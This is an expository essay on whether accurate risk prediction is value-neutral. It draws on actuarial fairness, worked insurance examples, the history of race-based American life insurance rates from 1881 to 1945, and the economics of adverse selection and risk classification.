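# Is accurate risk prediction a value-neutral objective for AI systems?

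## What accurate risk prediction is, and three senses of neutrality

Risk prediction is the estimation of how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be. Insurers have long used it to set prices, and banks, hospitals and courts now use statistical models to predict risk. Defenders of the practice often describe its aim, to predict as accurately as possible, as neutral among the people affected. Critics answer that someone has to choose what to predict and which information to use, and that the resulting predictions help some people and disadvantage others. The debate is oldest in insurance, the source of most of its vocabulary, and has since spread to machine learning, where developers build most systems by rewarding accurate prediction.

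### Pooling, premiums and classes

An insurance policy exchanges an uncertain loss for a fixed price, the premium. Insurers can offer this exchange because they pool many policies. Nobody can foresee which policyholders will have an accident, but the total over thousands of them is fairly steady. Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, give the example of a policy that pays nothing with probability 0.81, 50 euros with probability 0.18 and 100 euros with probability 0.01. Multiplying each payment by its probability and adding the results (0 + 9 + 1) gives an expected loss of 10 euros. The standard deviation is about 21 euros for the payment on a single policy, but about 0.21 euros for the average payment over 10,000 independent policies. An insurer that collects 10 euros from each customer, plus something for expenses and profit, can therefore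 be fairly confident of meeting its claims.

The example takes the probabilities as known, but in practice insurers estimate them from the records of groups. The American Academy of Actuaries described this method, called risk classification, in its 1980 *Risk Classification Statement of Principles*. The insurer sorts people into classes with similar characteristics, observes the losses of each class, and charges every member the class average. The Academy added that a class average does not predict what will happen to any one member, and that if insurers could foresee individual accidents there would be no reason for insurance. Competition pushes insurers towards finer classes. If one company charges everybody the same, a rival can attract its low-risk customers with a lower price, while people with higher expected losses have reason to stay. Economists call this tendency adverse selection.

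In machine learning, Y is the outcome (here, the loss), X is the set of features known about a person, and E[Y|X] is the average outcome among people with features X. A predictive model estimates E[Y|X]. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, show that this closely matches an actuary's table, which divides the population into cells and assigns each person the average outcome of their cell. With a single cell, everyone pays the same premium, and the only condition is that premiums cover claims. As the cells shrink, the premium approaches E[Y|X] for each exact combination of features. Community rating, which means one price for all or a price that varies only by a few permitted traits, therefore charges people an average, as does the most finely personalised tariff, but over larger cells.

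What changes along the scale is who bears which part of the uncertainty. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, write Θ for a variable that would capture a person's risk completely, and split the variance of losses in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|Θ)] + Var(E[Y|Θ])

The term E[Var(Y|Θ)] is the spread of outcomes among people with the same risk, and the insurer bears it. Var(E[Y|Θ]) is the spread of expected losses between people, and policyholders bear it when their premiums depend on their risk. Sharing losses among people with equal expected losses is called chance solidarity, and every insurance scheme provides it. Charging everyone the same premium adds risk solidarity, in which people with low expected losses help pay for those with high ones.

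### Actuarial fairness, calibration and parity

"Actuarial fairness" can mean that a premium matches the expected loss, which is a matter of accuracy alone, or that such a premium is just, which is a moral claim. The two meanings are easy to conflate. In its 1980 statement, the Academy went from prices that reflect expected costs to prices that are "valid and equitable" within a single sentence. In *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, the philosopher Xavier Landes (2015) examines this step, asking in what sense the match between premium and expected loss concerns fairness at all.

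The moral claim rests on the idea that people who run the same risk should pay the same price. Heras and colleagues contrast this with a solidaristic intuition, that people with lower risks should subsidise those with higher risks so that everyone can afford the cover they need. Actuaries recognise both ideas. In the monograph *On Risk Classification* (2011), the Academy called prices in proportion to expected cost "individual equity" and the goal of affordable cover for all or most of a group "social adequacy". It also conceded that a scheme can succeed without individual equity if its designers set the terms carefully and monitor the results.

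Three statistical terms recur in the modern debate. The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome occurs. A model is calibrated within groups if, in each group, the outcome occurs for a share p of the members to whom it assigns probability p. Group parity holds when predictions or prices have the same distribution in every group or, in a weaker form, the same average. Fröhlich and Williamson pair calibration with actuarial fairness and parity with solidarity. The two pairs conflict when base rates differ, because a calibrated model then gives the groups different average predictions.

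### Content, specification and effect

Calling a prediction value-neutral can mean several things. Philosophers of science have found the same ambiguity in the idea that science is value free, which Lacey (2002) proposed to treat as a conjunction of three ideas: impartiality, neutrality and autonomy. For predictions rather than theories, we can distinguish neutrality of content, specification and effect.

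A prediction is neutral in content if its truth does not depend on anyone's values. For example, the prediction that six per cent of a group of drivers will crash this year is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of drivers or insurers.

Risk prediction is neutral in specification if setting up the task requires no value judgement. Someone has to decide which outcome to record, for which population and from which features, and how heavily to penalise different errors. Actuaries accept that data do not settle all of this. In September 2023 the Actuarial Standards Board, which writes the profession's rules in the United States, approved a draft revision of its standard on risk classification. Under the draft, an actuary needs a rational explanation for using a characteristic but no proof that it causes losses, may rely on professional judgement where evidence is thin, and should expect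 that whether a characteristic is appropriate depends partly on "societal, regulatory, and industry practices". Academic researchers make comparable choices. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), which used an American survey, left out two outcomes closely related to sexual orientation after its researchers considered whether the ability to predict each outcome could foreseeably help or harm people. Leaving them out does not make the remaining predictions less true, but the choice of what to predict reflects a judgement about harm.

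Neutrality in effect means that using the prediction favours no party. This is a much stronger demand, because almost any price leaves somebody better off than some other price would. The Academy's 1980 formula was that differences in price should follow differences in expected cost "with no intended redistribution or subsidy among the classes", which concerns intentions rather than effects. Fröhlich and Williamson call insurance "not a neutral technology" because the way insurers divide the pool also depends on whom a society holds responsible for what. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (2024) that most definitions of algorithmic bias build in the decision-maker's interests, because they count departures from profit maximisation as bias.

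### The case for neutrality

A defender of neutrality can concede that accurate risk prediction is not neutral in effect and still have a strong argument. They can say that a true probability is the same for everyone, and that values enter only when someone acts on it. Suppose a driver has a 6% chance of a crash that costs 10,000, and a device would prevent the crash. The device saves money on average if it costs less than 600. A nervous driver might pay 900 for it and a reckless driver nothing, but both need the accurate figure of 6%.

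*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) puts the point in general form. In its example, the chance that someone has an infectious disease bears on whether they should go for a stroll and whether they should go to work in a nursing home, where a mistake would do far more harm. A loss function specifies how bad each action is under each outcome. When the outcome is yes or no, the true probability for a person is all the information about them needed to find the best action under any loss function. A simple rule, different for each loss function, converts that probability into the action. Under squared error the rule returns the probability itself, and under absolute error it returns 1 if the probability is at least one half and 0 otherwise. People with opposed aims will disagree about which rule to use, but they can all apply their rules to the same probability.

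Economists have reached a similar result about fairness. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues consider a planner who must fill a limited number of places, in a firm or loan programme for instance, and gives extra weight to the outcomes of a disadvantaged group. The planner multiplies each candidate's predicted outcome by the weight of the candidate's group, ranks the candidates by the result, and admits from the top. A planner who cares more about equality would change the weights, and hence the ranking, but would have no reason to change the predictions. Rambachan and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance" and show that it holds even when the data are biased, so long as they contain some signal about the outcome of interest. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, gives a practical example from college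 admissions, in which including variables such as race in the predictor could increase both equity and efficiency. "Blinding" the algorithm to those variables would therefore have reduced the equity it was meant to promote.

These results rest on two conditions. The guarantee for every loss function needs the true probabilities, and Gopalan and colleagues point out that learning those from a sample is impossible in general. Their substitute is an omnipredictor, a single learned model that, for every loss function in a broad family, does almost as well as the best rule in some fixed comparison class. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that moving such a model's outputs towards the true probabilities preserves the guarantee, which supports the intuition that more accuracy cannot hurt. But the true probabilities are conditional on X, and somebody chose X. The equity result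 assumes agreement on the outcome to predict, as Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions belong to specification, so the argument is hard to resist once people have settled the task, but it gives them no way to choose the task.

Predicting and acting are also harder to separate in insurance. A planner can apply weights to a prediction before using it, but an insurer that strictly follows actuarial fairness charges the predicted loss as the premium, so whoever chooses the features also sets the prices.

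### Four groups of drivers

This example has 1,000 drivers in four groups of 250, and every crash costs 10,000. The table shows each group's crash rate and what each member would pay under four schedules, leaving out expenses and profit.

| Group | Crash rate | Single price | Rated by area | Rated by age | Rated by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, older | 2% | 600 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Rural, young | 6% | 600 | 400 | 800 | 600 |
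| Urban, older | 6% | 600 | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| Urban, young | 10% | 600 | 800 | 800 | 1,000 |

The insurer should expect 60 crashes, and every schedule collects the 600,000 needed to pay for them. Every schedule is also calibrated for its own classes. Under rating by area, for instance, the 500 rural drivers pay 400 each, and their 20 crashes cost 200,000, or 400 per driver.

Rating by area and rating by age are equally accurate. The average squared difference between what a driver pays and what that driver costs is 5.60 million under both, against 5.64 million for the single price. Yet switching from area to age raises the bill of every rural young driver by 400 and lowers the bill of every urban older driver by 400, which moves 100,000 a year between two groups with exactly the same expected loss. The choice also affects which groups could complain of discrimination. Rating by area gives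 perfect parity between young and old, since half of each group pays 400 and half pays 800, but no parity between town and country. Rating by age gives perfect parity between town and country but none between young and old.

A good reply is that a serious forecaster would use both variables. Squared error then falls to 5.56 million, the lowest these two features allow, and the two groups with equal expected losses each pay 600. The tie arose only because each cruder schedule ignored a relevant variable, and nobody needs a view about the merits of the young or the old to prefer the better forecast.

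But some variables are always missing. Suppose that half of the rural young drivers cover long distances and crash at a rate of 9%, while the other half crash at 3%. Their shared price of 600 is the average of 900 and 300, just as the rural price of 400 averaged over young and old drivers. A single year's crash records would look the same whether the group was mixed in this way or every member had a 6% risk. Barry and Charpentier observe that Θ, the variable that would capture risk perfectly, "is never known". People came to dispute whether an individual has a true risk of that kind at all.

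Dividing drivers into more classes also leaves less data in each. A group of 250 drivers with a 6% crash rate has 15 crashes in an average year, but chance alone will often move the count to 11 or 19. Three more yes-or-no variables would divide the 1,000 drivers into 32 classes of about 31 people, each with roughly two crashes a year. Statistical methods that borrow information from similar classes reduce this problem but do not remove it. The Academy concluded in 1980, and again in 2011, that there is "no one statistically correct risk classification system", because finer classes group more similar people but yield less reliable averages. It says the choice of balance depends partly on the philosophy of the insurer's management and the judgement of the system's designer.

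Some classifications are still better than others. Of the schedules in the table, rating by both variables is the most accurate. But if collecting mileage next would reduce the error by the same amount as collecting credit history, there is no reason based on accuracy to prefer either, even though different people would pay more in each case.

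## Race-based life insurance rates, 1881 to 1945

In the early 1880s, two American life insurance companies began giving Black customers less cover for the same premium. They defended the change by citing death rates. The dispute that followed was an early public test of whether a company can rebut a charge of unfairness with accurate statistics.

### The prices of 1881

Prudential and Metropolitan Life sold industrial insurance, which paid for a working person's last illness and funeral. Agents went door to door collecting premiums of a few cents a week. In the 1870s the price depended on age but not on race. *Race(d) Futures* (Katzenstein, 2020) explains that very few Black Americans had been able to afford ordinary life insurance, so insurers had not previously had to consider their mortality. Once the companies had their own claims to study, they found that Black policyholders died at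 higher rates.

Metropolitan stopped accepting Black applicants in December 1880. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen 2009) describes a memorandum that Prudential's secretary, John F. Dryden, sent to agents in March 1881. Prudential would cut Black adults' benefits by a third for the same weekly premium and raise the weekly premium for Black children from three cents to five. Dryden gave "excessive mortality" as the reason. Later that year, Metropolitan resumed sales to Black customers, but with two-thirds of the benefits it gave white customers.

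Cutting the benefit by a third for the same premium is equivalent to raising the price by half, as the American Academy of Actuaries' *Book Review* of a history of these practices notes. If a premium buys one person $150 of cover and another person $100, the second pays 50% more for each dollar of cover.

Public records did show large differences in mortality. Savannah had 19.85 deaths per 1,000 white residents and 45.47 per 1,000 Black residents in 1880, according to *Relative Mortality Amongst White and Colored Races* (1882), a short notice in a medical journal. The city's mayor blamed poor hygiene and neglect of the sick. But a city's overall death rate is only a rough guide to the cost of insuring the people who apply for policies. Heen points out that the size of such gaps depends on the population studied, such as whether its members live in towns and what work they do.

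Fraternal and cooperative societies had between 40 and 50 per cent of the insurance market from 1880 to 1910, and many of them objected to pricing each member's risk separately. Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that policyholders of cooperative insurers paid the same rates regardless of age, health or race. This risk solidarity rarely crossed racial lines, because white societies generally refused Black members. Black Americans formed separate societies, which had to cover the cost of higher mortality from their own members' contributions.

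### The Massachusetts bill

In 1884, Julius Caesar Chappelle, the only Black member of the Massachusetts House of Representatives, introduced a bill to stop life insurers from discriminating by race. He was elected in 1883 and served until 1886, according to the State Library of Massachusetts' *Julius Caesar Chappelle and Black Boston* (2020).

Its opponents relied on the death rates. Representative Williams, who chaired the insurance committee, said he would do anything to prevent discrimination based on colour, but that this was "a matter of business". Senator Thomas called the higher Black death rate indisputable and argued that the legislature had no power to change it, whatever its cause.

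Chappelle and his allies replied that past deaths were a poor guide to the future. According to the historian Dan Bouk, whose account Ochigame summarises, they emphasised what Black Americans could achieve now that slavery had ended. Their argument was partly about accuracy, because a life insurer has to forecast deaths decades ahead and many of the people in the existing records had lived in slavery. Anyone who used those records to price a child's policy was assuming that the conditions that produced them would last.

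The bill passed. It banned separate premiums and reduced benefits, and required equal rates for Black and white people "of the same age, sex, general condition of health and prospect of longevity". An insurer could still reject a Black applicant, but on request it had to supply a doctor's certificate stating that the rejection was based on health and expected lifespan, not colour. The ban is still in force as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 122*, with a maximum fine of 100 dollars.

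John Tarbox, the state's insurance commissioner, objected in 1887 that the law "forbids a proper distinction". He argued that if a shorter-lived class paid the same premiums, the longer-lived class would bear more than its share of the cost. Katzenstein observes that the campaigners largely accepted the principle behind this objection. They asked for equal prices for equal risks and denied that race was a sound measure of risk. This position made the bill easier to defend in a private market, but it left them without a reply if discrimination had produced a real difference in mortality.

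T. McCants Stewart, a Black lawyer who campaigned for a similar law in New York, also used an argument that did not depend on mortality. He defended the law on the same grounds as equal access to inns, theatres and trains, which had to serve the whole public. An officer of the Equitable Life Insurance Company had written to him offering insurance, but when the officer visited his office and saw that he was Black, he told Stewart he could not have a white man's rates.

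### How insurers responded

Connecticut passed a similar law in 1887, followed by Ohio in 1889, New York in 1891, Michigan in 1893 and Minnesota in 1895. New Jersey also passed one, in 1894 according to Katzenstein and in 1902 according to Heen. Rhode Island adopted a law and later repealed it.

These laws regulated prices but could not make insurers seek Black customers. Most insurers told their agents not to solicit Black customers in states with these laws, and Prudential stopped soliciting them anywhere. Metropolitan kept its lower benefits for Black customers in other states until 1894, when it decided it could charge everyone the same if it required each Black applicant to pass a full medical examination.

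That arrangement lasted until 1907, when new mortality tables again showed a large racial gap. Metropolitan then created a separate line of "substandard" policies. Black customers could still buy a standard policy, but the agent who sold it earned no commission. John Hancock, the third large industrial insurer, never set separate rates, according to an expert witness for the company in later litigation. It did not seek Black customers or pay commission on their policies until about 1953. Of the roughly 70 million industrial policies it sold up to 1967, about 550,000 went to African Americans, and about 400,000 of those were sold in 1954 or later. A company could therefore follow an equal-price rule and still leave most Black families without its insurance.

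### Hoffman's study

Frederick Hoffman, Prudential's statistician, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* in 1896. He reported that Black mortality was nearly twice white mortality in most age groups, and attributed the difference to inherited racial traits and low morality. He predicted that Black Americans would die out, and denied that charity or public programmes could improve their condition. According to Barry and Charpentier, he also argued that equal rates would be statistically inequitable, so refusing Black applicants was the only way to comply with the new laws. The journal note *Race and Mortality* (1902) quotes a later article in which he called equal rates "the height of folly" and put the death rate from tuberculosis among Black adults at nearly four times the white rate.

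Hoffman's figures could be right even if his explanation was wrong. Heen notes that Hoffman later linked tuberculosis and cancer in the general population to social and environmental conditions, an explanation he had not applied to Black mortality. Some of his contemporaries did apply it. In 1898 a writer in *The Independent*, a magazine that covered insurance, called the mortality gap unhappy but not hopeless and expected it to disappear slowly. W. E. B. Du Bois published a study of Black Americans' health in 1906, and in 1915 the Assistant Surgeon General said the causes of the gap were socio-economic and could be remedied, according to *Disparities in Black Health*. *Managing risk, managing race* (Wiggins 2013) finds that leading actuaries and statisticians already knew by about 1900 that slavery and its aftermath had distributed risk unequally.

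The cause of the mortality gap between Black and white Americans matters little for predicting next year's claims, but a great deal for predicting mortality over the next fifty years. Hoffman wrongly predicted that Black Americans would die out. Chappelle was right that Black mortality could fall, but the gap closed much more slowly than his supporters had hoped, and the insurers better predicted whether race would remain a predictor of deaths. In 1939 a committee of the state insurance commissioners' association reported that mortality had fallen among both Black and white industrial policyholders. Black mortality was still 83% higher than white mortality on average, and more than twice as high between the ages of 10 and 40.

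Accuracy does not explain why insurers chose race as the variable. A Metropolitan study of its industrial policyholders from 1911 to 1916 found that, at ages 35 to 44, the death rate of Black men was 20% higher than that of white men, whose rate was more than 72% higher than that of white women. At ages 25 to 34, the racial gap was 54% and the gap between white men and white women was 38%. Yet the industrial insurers charged men and women the same. White women therefore subsidised white men, and the companies did not treat this as an injustice that pricing had to correct. Heen concludes that the companies took white men as the norm for standard prices.

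### Accurate figures and past injustice

The strongest objection to the 1881 prices holds even if the mortality figures were correct. Suppose that dangerous work, bad housing and exclusion from medical care raise a group's death rate by half. An insurer that predicts this correctly and charges for it makes people who already live shorter lives pay 50% more for a funeral policy. Katzenstein argues that such pricing turns the cost of a public wrong into a private debt owed by its victims. The insurer doesn't need a theory of racial inferiority to do this. *Black Capitalism and the City*, in Places Journal, argues that it is enough to sort people into groups and treat past disadvantage as a prediction of future disadvantage.

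Such prices may also prolong the conditions they are based on. A family that pays more for burial cover has less to spend on food, rent and doctors, and a smaller payment after a death leaves the survivors poorer. This is plausible, but the historical accounts do not measure how much the 1881 prices affected later mortality. The evidence is better for property insurance. Ito's *Supposedly 'fair' algorithms can perpetuate discrimination* describes a federal panel's 1968 findings on redlining, the practice of refusing to insure whole districts. Lenders required insurance, so residents of those districts could not borrow to buy or repair buildings, and the resulting decay made the districts riskier to insure.

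Insurers replied that they had not caused the mortality and had no duty to remedy it. They also argued that if Black policyholders paid less than their expected losses, white policyholders would have to pay the difference. In industrial insurance, most of those white policyholders were poor too. This is a serious reply, because a ban on separate prices spreads the cost of the harm among an insurer's customers without making anyone live longer, and those customers may be no more responsible for the harm than the insurer is.

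A rough calculation suggests that a large insurer could have charged everyone the same price at modest cost to each white customer. In Metropolitan's study, 12.5% of the people insured were Black. If their expected losses were 50% higher than those of white policyholders and everyone bought the same amount of cover, a single price would be 6.25% above the old white price (0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × 1.5 = 1.0625) and 29% below the old Black price. The calculation ignores any change in who buys insurance, and the cost to each white customer would be much higher at an insurer with mostly Black customers. Whether white customers owed even 6.25% more is a moral question that no one could settle with better mortality data.

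### The end of separate rates

In 1948 Metropolitan stopped selling substandard plans and began equalising future death benefits on its existing industrial policies. The racial gap in mortality had not closed, but death rates had fallen for everyone, so the company could equalise its terms while lowering prices overall. Heen attributes the wider change in the industry to pressure from civil rights groups, changes in the market and the discrediting of biological theories of race after the Second World War. In the early 1960s the industry adopted a common mortality table for Black and white policyholders.

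Old policies stayed in force for decades. In a 1988 survey by the state commissioners' association, 22 companies said they were still collecting race-based premiums on policies already in force. In 2000 American General agreed to pay $206 million in restitution, mainly to Black policyholders in five southern states, some of whom were still paying up to a third more than white customers that year. Prudential acknowledged the same year that it had used race-based rates and said it had stopped in the 1950s, according to Insurance Journal's *Racial Discrimination Allegations* (2000). MetLife, formerly Metropolitan, settled a lawsuit in 2002 after setting aside $250 million for related costs, and John Hancock agreed to pay $24.4 million in 2009.

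### "Unfairly discriminatory"

In 1945 Congress confirmed that the states would regulate insurance. Over the next few years most states adopted laws, mainly for property and liability insurance, under which rates must not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". The ban on excessive rates protects customers from overcharging, and the ban on inadequate rates protects them from an insurer that cannot pay its claims. The word "unfairly" implies that some discrimination in price is fair, which is the same distinction Tarbox had made when he contrasted an odious discrimination with a proper one.

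In 1909, the Kansas insurance regulator said that a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it treats similar people in the same way, a definition Barry and Charpentier cite. Insurers and regulators generally took "similar" to mean similar in expected cost. On that reading, insurers may lawfully charge two classes different prices if their losses differ by a corresponding amount, and charging them the same price can be unfair. Metropolitan's company historian reasoned this way about the 1907 tables, writing that to keep equal premiums "would have been discrimination against the whites".

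The definition does not specify which similarities count. Insurers charged white men and white women in their late thirties the same industrial premiums despite their very different death rates, but often gave Black and white men of that age different terms even though their death rates were closer. A test of expected cost also allows insurers to use race when it predicts losses, so a legislature that wants to prohibit this has to name race explicitly, as Massachusetts did in 1884.

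According to *The Shifting Rhetoric of Insurance Denial*, insurers once openly rejected applicants for lacking the right character. After state legislatures began to require statistics, judgements about character still influenced the choice of criteria, but insurers now expressed them in terms of risk. In the 1970s, the cost-based reading of fairness became the core of the industry's public campaign for actuarial fairness.

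## The economic argument for accurate pricing, 1963 to 1986

The insurers of the 1880s defended their prices as fair between policyholders. Between 1963 and 1986, economists developed a different defence, based on consequences. They argued that when people can choose whether to insure, prices that follow expected losses let more people buy the cover they want. They also showed that a better forecast can leave everyone worse off.

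### Insurance at expected cost

Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, assumed that most people are risk-averse, meaning that an extra dollar is worth less to them the more they already have. Suppose someone has an even chance of losing all of their $100 and values wealth at its square root. Without insurance, their expected utility is 5, the average of 10 and 0. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a premium of $50, the expected loss, they keep $50 for certain, which gives a utility of 7.07. The insurer avoids almost all of the risk by pooling many customers, so the customer gains and nobody loses. Economists call an arrangement efficient when nobody can gain further without someone else losing.

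This customer would pay a premium of up to 75, or one and a half times their expected loss of 50, because having 25 for certain would also give them a utility of 5. The margin above the expected loss has to cover the insurer's expenses and any extra cost of sharing a price with riskier people. Arrow reported that in 1958 expenses were 51.6% of premiums on individual health policies but only 9.5% on group policies, which implies prices of about 2.1 and 1.1 times expected claims. Someone willing to pay 1.5 times would therefore buy the group policy and refuse the individual one, however accurately the insurer had predicted their claims. Arrow thought this difference was a very strong argument for widespread plans, including compulsory ones.

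Arrow also wrote that, in theory, insurance "requires for its full social benefit a maximum possible discrimination of risks", with higher premiums for groups that are ill more often. In practice, Blue Cross, a network of American hospital insurance plans, tended to charge people similar premiums. Arrow described this as a redistribution from the healthy to the sick, and wrote that real competition would end it through adverse selection, as rivals drew away the healthiest members.

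Arrow followed his case for fine classification with a leading argument against it in the next paragraph. He saw value in equal premiums because a plan that promises everyone the same premium, whatever happens to their health, insures them against falling into a more expensive class. He compared this to life insurance with a level premium, which does not rise as the policyholder ages.

### Moral hazard

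Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because they do not bear the full loss. Arrow's examples were carelessness with fire and the extra treatment that patients and doctors choose when an insurer pays.

Suppose that winter tyres cost 100 and reduce a driver's chance of a 10,000 crash from 6% to 4%. They save 200 on average, so an uninsured driver has good reason to buy them. A driver with full cover at a flat premium of 600 does not. If the insurer can check the tyres, it can restore the incentive by charging 400 with them and 600 without. If it cannot check, it can make the driver pay part of every loss. But the driver would have to pay half of each loss for the tyres to recover their cost on average, and so would lose half the protection.

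Moral hazard therefore supports accurate pricing of risks that people can change. Bond and Crocker showed in *Smoking, Skydiving, and Knitting* (1991) that when insurers classify customers by their consumption of products associated with risk, a competitive market can sometimes reach the outcome that a fully informed planner would choose. Moral hazard does not support pricing by age, sex or inherited disease, because people cannot change these in response to a higher premium. For those traits, the economic case for accurate pricing depends on adverse selection.

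### The price spiral

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof analysed markets in which one side knows more than the other, using the example of second-hand cars. Owners know whether their car is good, while buyers know only the average quality. When the price falls, owners of good cars withdraw them and the average gets worse. Siegelman (2024), in *Risky Business*, explains that price in such markets both balances supply and demand and determines the quality of what is on sale. If quality falls fast enough, trade can stop. In insurance, the buyer usually knows more, and a price rise drives away the people who are cheapest to cover.

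Suppose people's expected losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. Each person knows their own expected loss and will pay up to 1.25 times that amount for full cover. The insurer has to charge everyone the same price. It starts at the population average, 500, and each year resets the price to the average cost of the people who bought cover.

| Price | Who buys | Average cost of buyers |
|---|---|---|
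| 500 | Expected loss above 400 | 700 |
| 700 | Expected loss above 560 | 780 |
| 780 | Expected loss above 624 | 812 |
| 833 | Expected loss above 667 | 833 |

The price settles near 833, and only a third of people are insured, although that third accounts for more than half of all expected losses. If the insurer knew each person's expected loss and charged exactly that, everyone would buy.

The result depends heavily on how much people will pay for cover. If they will pay twice their expected loss, the common price settles near 667 and two thirds of them buy. In general, if they will pay k times their expected loss, the price settles at 1,000k/(2k − 1) and the uninsured share is 1/(2k − 1). The market disappears at k = 1, and four fifths of people have cover at k = 3. We can measure the benefit of insurance as the difference between what people would pay for cover and what they cost to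 insure. Charging everyone the same price loses 44% of the possible benefit when k is 1.25 and 11% when k is 2.

The spread of risks also matters. If expected losses ran only from 400 to 600, a price of 500 would keep everybody in the market, even at k = 1.25, because the safest people would be willing to pay up to 500. A ban on an accurate predictor can therefore do great damage in one market and very little in another, and a legislature cannot determine from theory alone which kind of market it is regulating.

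The spiral also requires buyers to know something about their own risk. If nobody in the example did, everyone would expect to lose 500, be willing to pay up to 625, and therefore buy at 500. Adverse selection comes from the gap between what customers and insurers know, so insurers can prevent it by knowing as much as their customers. Predicting risk better than customers can has no further effect on selection.

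### Partial cover for low risks

In the spiral, every policy gives full cover. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) lets insurers choose the amount of cover as well as the price. Customers in the model differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know and insurers do not. Each person buys at most one policy, and new insurers can enter freely. The market is in equilibrium when no policy on sale loses money and no new policy could break even.

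If insurers could tell customers apart, each person would buy full cover at a price equal to their own expected loss. Suppose, as before, that people have 100 to lose and their utility is the square root of their wealth. High-risk people have a 50% chance of losing the 100 and low-risk people have a 20% chance, so full cover would cost 50 for a high-risk person and 20 for a low-risk person.

When insurers cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones, they might sell everyone the same policy at a price based on the average risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that this cannot last. Low-risk customers pay more than their claims cost, so a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower price. Low-risk customers switch, while high-risk customers stay because they value the lost cover more. The original policy then covers only high-risk customers and loses money.

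Only a pair of policies can survive. High risks buy full cover for 50. Low risks pay only 0.20 per unit of cover and would like to insure all 100 at that rate, but insurers limit them to about 24 in this example so that high risks will not want the cheap policy. This leaves low risks as well off as if they had a certain 75, compared with 80 under full cover and 64 with no insurance. Siegelman explains that in practice a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, can separate the two groups.

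High risks gain nothing from the limit on low risks' cover. They would pay 50 for full cover even if there were no low risks in the market. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high risks admitted their accident probabilities, some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off. An accurate predictor would have the same effect, raising low risks' cover from 24 to 100 without making high risks worse off. This defence does not apply to the 1881 life insurance prices, which took cover away from Black customers.

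These results hold even if customers do not know their risk precisely. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that similar problems arise when people with different risks also differ in some trait that affects how much insurance they buy, and insurers discover the link.

A more serious difficulty is that the market may have no equilibrium. In the example, if fewer than about one in five people are high risks, low risks would prefer a shared policy to their limited one. An insurer could profitably offer it, but shared policies cannot last either. Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote that they had found no simple intuitive explanation for the lack of an equilibrium.

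Later economists changed the assumptions about how insurers respond to each other. *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014) uses a version in which an insurer may lose money on its high-risk policy and recover the loss from its low-risk policy. Low risks can benefit from paying this subsidy because it makes the high-risk policy more attractive to high risks, which lets insurers offer more cover on the low-risk policy. With the numbers above, low risks benefit whenever fewer than about 29% of people are high risks. In this version, high risks gain from the presence of low risks, so an accurate predictor would make high risks worse off.

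### Using an imperfect predictor

Real predictors rarely reveal a person's risk completely. In 1986 Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow asked what happens when insurers can observe, at no cost, a trait that is only correlated with risk. Dionne and Rothschild divide the answer into three cases. The table applies them to the example, with a population split into two equal categories and a subsidy threshold of 29%.

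| High risks overall | High risks in each category | Effect of using the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% and 60% | No change |
| 40% | 20% and 60% | The safer category gains and nobody loses |
| 20% | 10% and 30% | The safer category gains and the riskier one loses |

When half the population are high risks, no subsidy exists with or without the trait, so using it changes nothing. When 40% are high risks, using the trait creates a safer category in which the subsidy becomes worthwhile, and both the low and the high risks in that category benefit. When 20% are high risks, they already receive a subsidy without the trait, and using it makes everyone in the riskier category worse off, including the low risks.

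The price spiral gives similar results. Suppose insurers learn only whether each person's expected loss is above or below 500. If people will pay 1.25 times their expected loss, the upper half's price stays at 833 and the same people buy. The lower half is offered a price of 417, and a third of them buy. The insured share of the population rises from a third to a half, and nobody pays more. If people will pay twice their expected loss, the insured share rises from two thirds to five sixths, but the upper half's price rises from 667 to 750.

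Crocker and Snow proved that banning a costless predictor is inefficient even when its use would hurt some people. A government could let insurers use the predictor and then tax each policy according to its terms and the buyer's category, so that some people gained and nobody lost. Casey Rothschild, in *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011), extended this result to predictors that are costly to use. He proposed that the government provide everyone with partial insurance at a single price, which would preserve the subsidy to high-risk people, and then let private insurers classify customers for additional coverage.

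These theorems compare a ban on classification with classification plus compensation. They do not show that classification alone is better than a ban. Dionne and Rothschild accept that someone who is concerned about high-risk people could reasonably prefer the ban, and they warn that governments may not know enough to design the compensation, especially where technology is changing quickly, as in genetic testing.

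Compensation can fail for another reason in the spiral example. A flat tax on the lower half's policies would have to reach 250 each to bring the upper half's price back from 750 to 667. The lower half's price would then also return to 667, and every new buyer would leave. Crocker and Snow avoid this problem because everyone in their model buys some cover and the government can set a different tax for each kind of policy.

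### When better forecasts destroy insurance

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a harm from accurate prediction that does not depend on how insurers treat their customers. Insurance protects people against uncertain losses, so once everyone knows who will suffer a loss, it is too late to insure against it.

Suppose two neighbours each have 100, and a flood will destroy everything one of them owns. Each is equally likely to be the victim, and each one's utility is the square root of their wealth. If they agree in advance to share whatever is left, each is certain to have 50, which gives a utility of 7.07. If a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the safe neighbour has no reason to share. One neighbour then keeps 100 and the other has nothing, so before the forecast each has an expected utility of 5, the same as with no insurance.

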